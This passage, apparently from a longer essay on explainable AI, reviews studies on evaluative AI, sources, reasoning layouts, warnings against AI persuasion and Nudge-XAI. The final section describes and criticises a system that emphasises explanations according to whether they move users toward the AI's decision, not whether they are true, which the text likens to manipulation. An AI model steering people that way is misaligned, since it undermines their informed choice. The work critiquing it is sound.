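Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed *evaluative AI* in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Such a system gives users evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to them, rather than recommending an answer. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool of this kind for photographs of skin lesions. Users can see the evidence for and against several diagnoses, not just the evidence supporting the model's prediction.

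Le and colleagues calculate how strongly each fact supports an option:

Weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the option is correct ÷ probability of the fact if it is not)

A positive weight supports the option, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither. Suppose the bank has studied how past borrowers who repaid their loans differed from those who defaulted, and applies the results to Emil.

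| Fact about Emil | Share of those who repaid | Share of those who defaulted | Weight for "Emil will repay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns at least €60,000 | 40% | 10% | +1.39 |
| Has missed no payments | 80% | 40% | +0.69 |
| Employer is about to close | 1% | 8% | −2.08 |

The weights add up to zero, so these facts together make Emil neither a better nor a worse risk than borrowers in general. An explanation meant to justify lending to him could leave out the last row. But the total is correct only if the facts are independent. If people with high incomes rarely miss payments, adding the first two weights counts some of the evidence in his favor twice.

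The officer can also discount evidence that she knows is irrelevant. For example, she might know that Emil has already found another job. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor who disregards the patient's hair in a photograph of a skin lesion, even though the model gives the hair a high weight.

Le and colleagues tested the approach by asking non-experts to judge from six facts about a house whether it would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw evidence about all three prices but no prediction. The third group made better decisions than the first and agreed with the AI's incorrect predictions less often. It disagreed with correct predictions slightly more often than the first group, but less often than the second.

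The third group was not fully independent of the AI. The researchers had balanced the data so that each price range was equally common. As a result, the model always predicted the range with the most total evidence, and anyone who added up the evidence would arrive at the same answer. Participants' comments also show that this group focused more on the evidence provided than on what they already knew. Showing people evidence for every option instead of a recommendation can still leave them dependent on how the model selects and weights the facts.

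Evaluating several options takes more work than accepting one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study in a clinical setting, concedes that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations and suggests using evaluative AI when a decision has serious consequences and people have time to think. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best when an organisation has to make many decisions. A bank might therefore use evaluative AI for a mortgage but not for thousands of small overdrafts. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment are a lighter version of evaluative AI.

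### Sources and contradictions

Chatbots increasingly link to sources, which lets the user check an answer without relying on the chatbot's argument. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps. They gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional language model supplied the answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

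The last column of the table is the average of people's accuracy on the questions Theta got right and those it got wrong.

| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

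Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. People with sources still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. The questions were unusually misleading, because Kim and colleagues had picked ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly.

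Sources alone did best here partly because Theta was wrong so often. If people agreed at the same rates with a more accurate system, sources plus an explanation would work better than sources alone once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Most current chatbots are probably above that level on questions like these. Participants also rated answers with both sources and an explanation as better justified than answers with sources alone.

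Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened at least one source, compared with 24.2% if they had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Clicking didn't guarantee a correct answer, even though the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Broken links or invented references would presumably help less, and could make a wrong answer look better supported.

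When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people spent an average of 83 seconds on a question if they had sources to check and 53 seconds if they didn't. They were also more confident with sources (5.43 versus 4.92 on a seven-point scale), though most of their answers were still wrong. Some participants said just having links made a response seem more credible.

Contradictions in an explanation can also alert users to a mistake. One of Theta's responses put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the contradictions arose by accident, so those three questions may have been easier for other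 reasons.

Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. This seems promising because users can check a contradiction without knowing the subject. However, it would not help with an explanation that is consistent but false, and users might take a lack of highlighting as a sign that an answer is correct.

### Plans and plain steps

When a chatbot shows its reasoning, the layout may affect how easily people find mistakes. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six layouts in a study of 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved the same problems in each layout. The researchers then put a single error, such as a miscalculation, into some of the solutions and asked participants to find any errors.

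The table shows the three most popular layouts. A false alarm means that someone reported an error in a correct solution.

| | Preferred overall | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that the layouts people prefer are not the ones that best help them check an answer, but the numbers are very small. Plans received 13 votes and plain text 11. The false alarm rates are consistent with people wrongly flagging 5 of 26 correct solutions for plans and 2 of 26 for plain text, so the difference appears to be only three responses. Plain text's advantage in locating errors is more convincing. If people found 21 of 22 errors in plain text and 12 of 21 in plans, as the percentages suggest, chance alone would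 rarely produce such a gap.

Participants also judged what helped them better than the overall preferences imply. They most often chose plain text as the best layout for noticing errors, and rated it the easiest to understand and the one they would rely on most. For locating an error, they most often chose the series of smaller problems, and they did locate errors well with it. A plan might make errors harder to find because the reader has to compare two descriptions of the same reasoning. But the layouts also differed in length and wording, so the safest conclusion is that adding structure doesn't necessarily make reasoning easier to check.

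### Warnings

A warning takes only a few seconds to read. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with language models meant to change their minds. The topic was housing policy in the first experiment and one of 15 political issues in the second. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can make honest mistakes, but that people can also instruct them to persuade and that they may present information selectively.

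Without a warning, people's attitudes moved an average of 8.42 points on a 100-point scale toward the side the AI argued for. The warning reduced this shift by about 48%. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no significant further difference. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

Orchinik and Rand interpret their finding on trust as a sign that the warning protected people against persuasion without making them generally suspicious. But people who trust AI as much as before might still discount what it tells them in a particular conversation. Every participant talked to an AI assigned to persuade them, and most of the issues had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments could not measure whether the warning made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The warning might also have reduced the effect of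 the models that talked people out of conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' study. Orchinik and Rand leave the warning's effect on helpful persuasion to later research.

### Less reliance on right and wrong advice

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a warning with both good and bad advice. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult LSAT logic questions and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. Another also saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, a third saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a fourth received guidance that didn't state the answer outright.

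These measures could significantly reduce reliance on wrong advice, but they generally reduced reliance on right advice too. Only the disclaimer made people's reliance more appropriate, and only on the logic questions. This may be because people can check a logical argument but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people view the advice less favourably. Withholding the answer helped people stick to their own correct judgments in both tasks, but they took significantly longer.

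Being more independent can therefore make a user less accurate. In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, the officer made 76 correct decisions with the advice alone, switching to the system's answer in half of their disagreements. Suppose a disclaimer makes her switch in only a quarter of them, regardless of who is right. Her error recovery rises from 30% to 45%, the same as with the informative explanation, so a bank that measured only overreliance would count the disclaimer as a success. But she makes only 74 correct decisions, compared with 84 with the explanation, because she rejects 15 of the 20 corrections that would have helped her.

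In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants answered only four questions each and committed to an answer before seeing the advice. The measures it tested might help more with people who would otherwise accept the first thing they read. Microsoft cautions designers that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises testing them with a system's actual users.

The extra effort can be worthwhile even when it doesn't make today's decisions more accurate. The officer needs skills of her own because she may one day have to decide without the system, or notice that it has stopped working properly. The 2024 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is encouraging because people's skills improved while their decisions with the AI stayed as accurate. Measuring only the decisions would have missed that improvement. But effort on every routine file leaves less for the difficult ones, and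 users who find a design tiresome may look for ways around it. It seems sensible to ask for effort mainly where the system is often wrong and the user has some way of finding out.

### Steering users towards better decisions

If people won't put in the effort, a system could select explanations that lead them to the right decision. In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) call this Nudge-XAI. They based it on *libertarian paternalism*, the idea of guiding people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

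They tested it in a simulated stock market, where participants traded with a million virtual yen for 45 days. Each day, a system predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same, and showed explanations for all three possibilities. A robot emphasised some of these explanations by raising its voice, swinging its left arm and lighting up its eyes. Meanwhile, an AI model decided how much stock the participant should hold, and another predicted how she would react to each pattern of emphasis. The system then applied this rule:

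Chosen emphasis = the one with the smallest expected difference between the user's predicted decision and the AI's decision

Fukuchi and Yamada later sorted the 51 participants into four groups by how they traded. Sixteen followed the AI's decisions closely and earned the most. Ten traded cautiously and came second. Another 14 followed the AI but reacted too slowly to its decisions to sell, and 11 often made the opposite decision to the AI's. Fukuchi and Yamada take this variety as evidence that the system respected freedom of choice, and conclude that it enhanced users' autonomy.

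The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the sorting method produces as many groups as the researchers ask for, and the analysis had no comparison group without nudges to show whether anyone became more autonomous. Some of the variety may only mean that the nudges didn't work. If they had worked perfectly, everyone would have traded like the AI, leaving no variety to count as evidence of autonomy. Fukuchi and Yamada even suggest adjusting the strength of the nudges to bring the slow and contrary traders closer to the AI's decisions.

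Steering could still be compatible with autonomy. Any display has to emphasise something, and participants remained free to place any order they liked. Someone who wants to make money might agree in advance to let the system choose what to emphasise, much as she might ask a friend to remind her only of the reasons for going to the gym. She would then accept how she formed her beliefs, as Christman's account of autonomy requires. If the AI is better at trading, she also gets more of what she wants.

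The objection to this rule is that it depends only on whether an explanation will bring the user closer to the AI's decision, not on whether the explanation is true or relevant. This is very close to what Klenk calls manipulation. If a loan system built this way had decided that the bank should lend to Emil, it would play down his employer's letter whenever it predicted that the letter would turn the officer against the loan. The rule would work the same way if the AI's decision were wrong. Fukuchi and Yamada hope that freedom of choice will let users avoid such mistakes, but acknowledge that they still need to test this with a less reliable AI.

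The second answer is more convincing for the system they built. Being free to reject a recommendation is part of autonomy, but it is of limited use to an officer who doesn't see the reasons for rejecting it. Her consent would count for more if she could easily find the information that the system had made less prominent. Developers could also change the system's aim, so that its emphasis brings users as close as possible to the decisions they would make after considering all the evidence. To estimate those decisions, developers would need some users to review all the evidence, which is the effort the nudge was meant to spare them.
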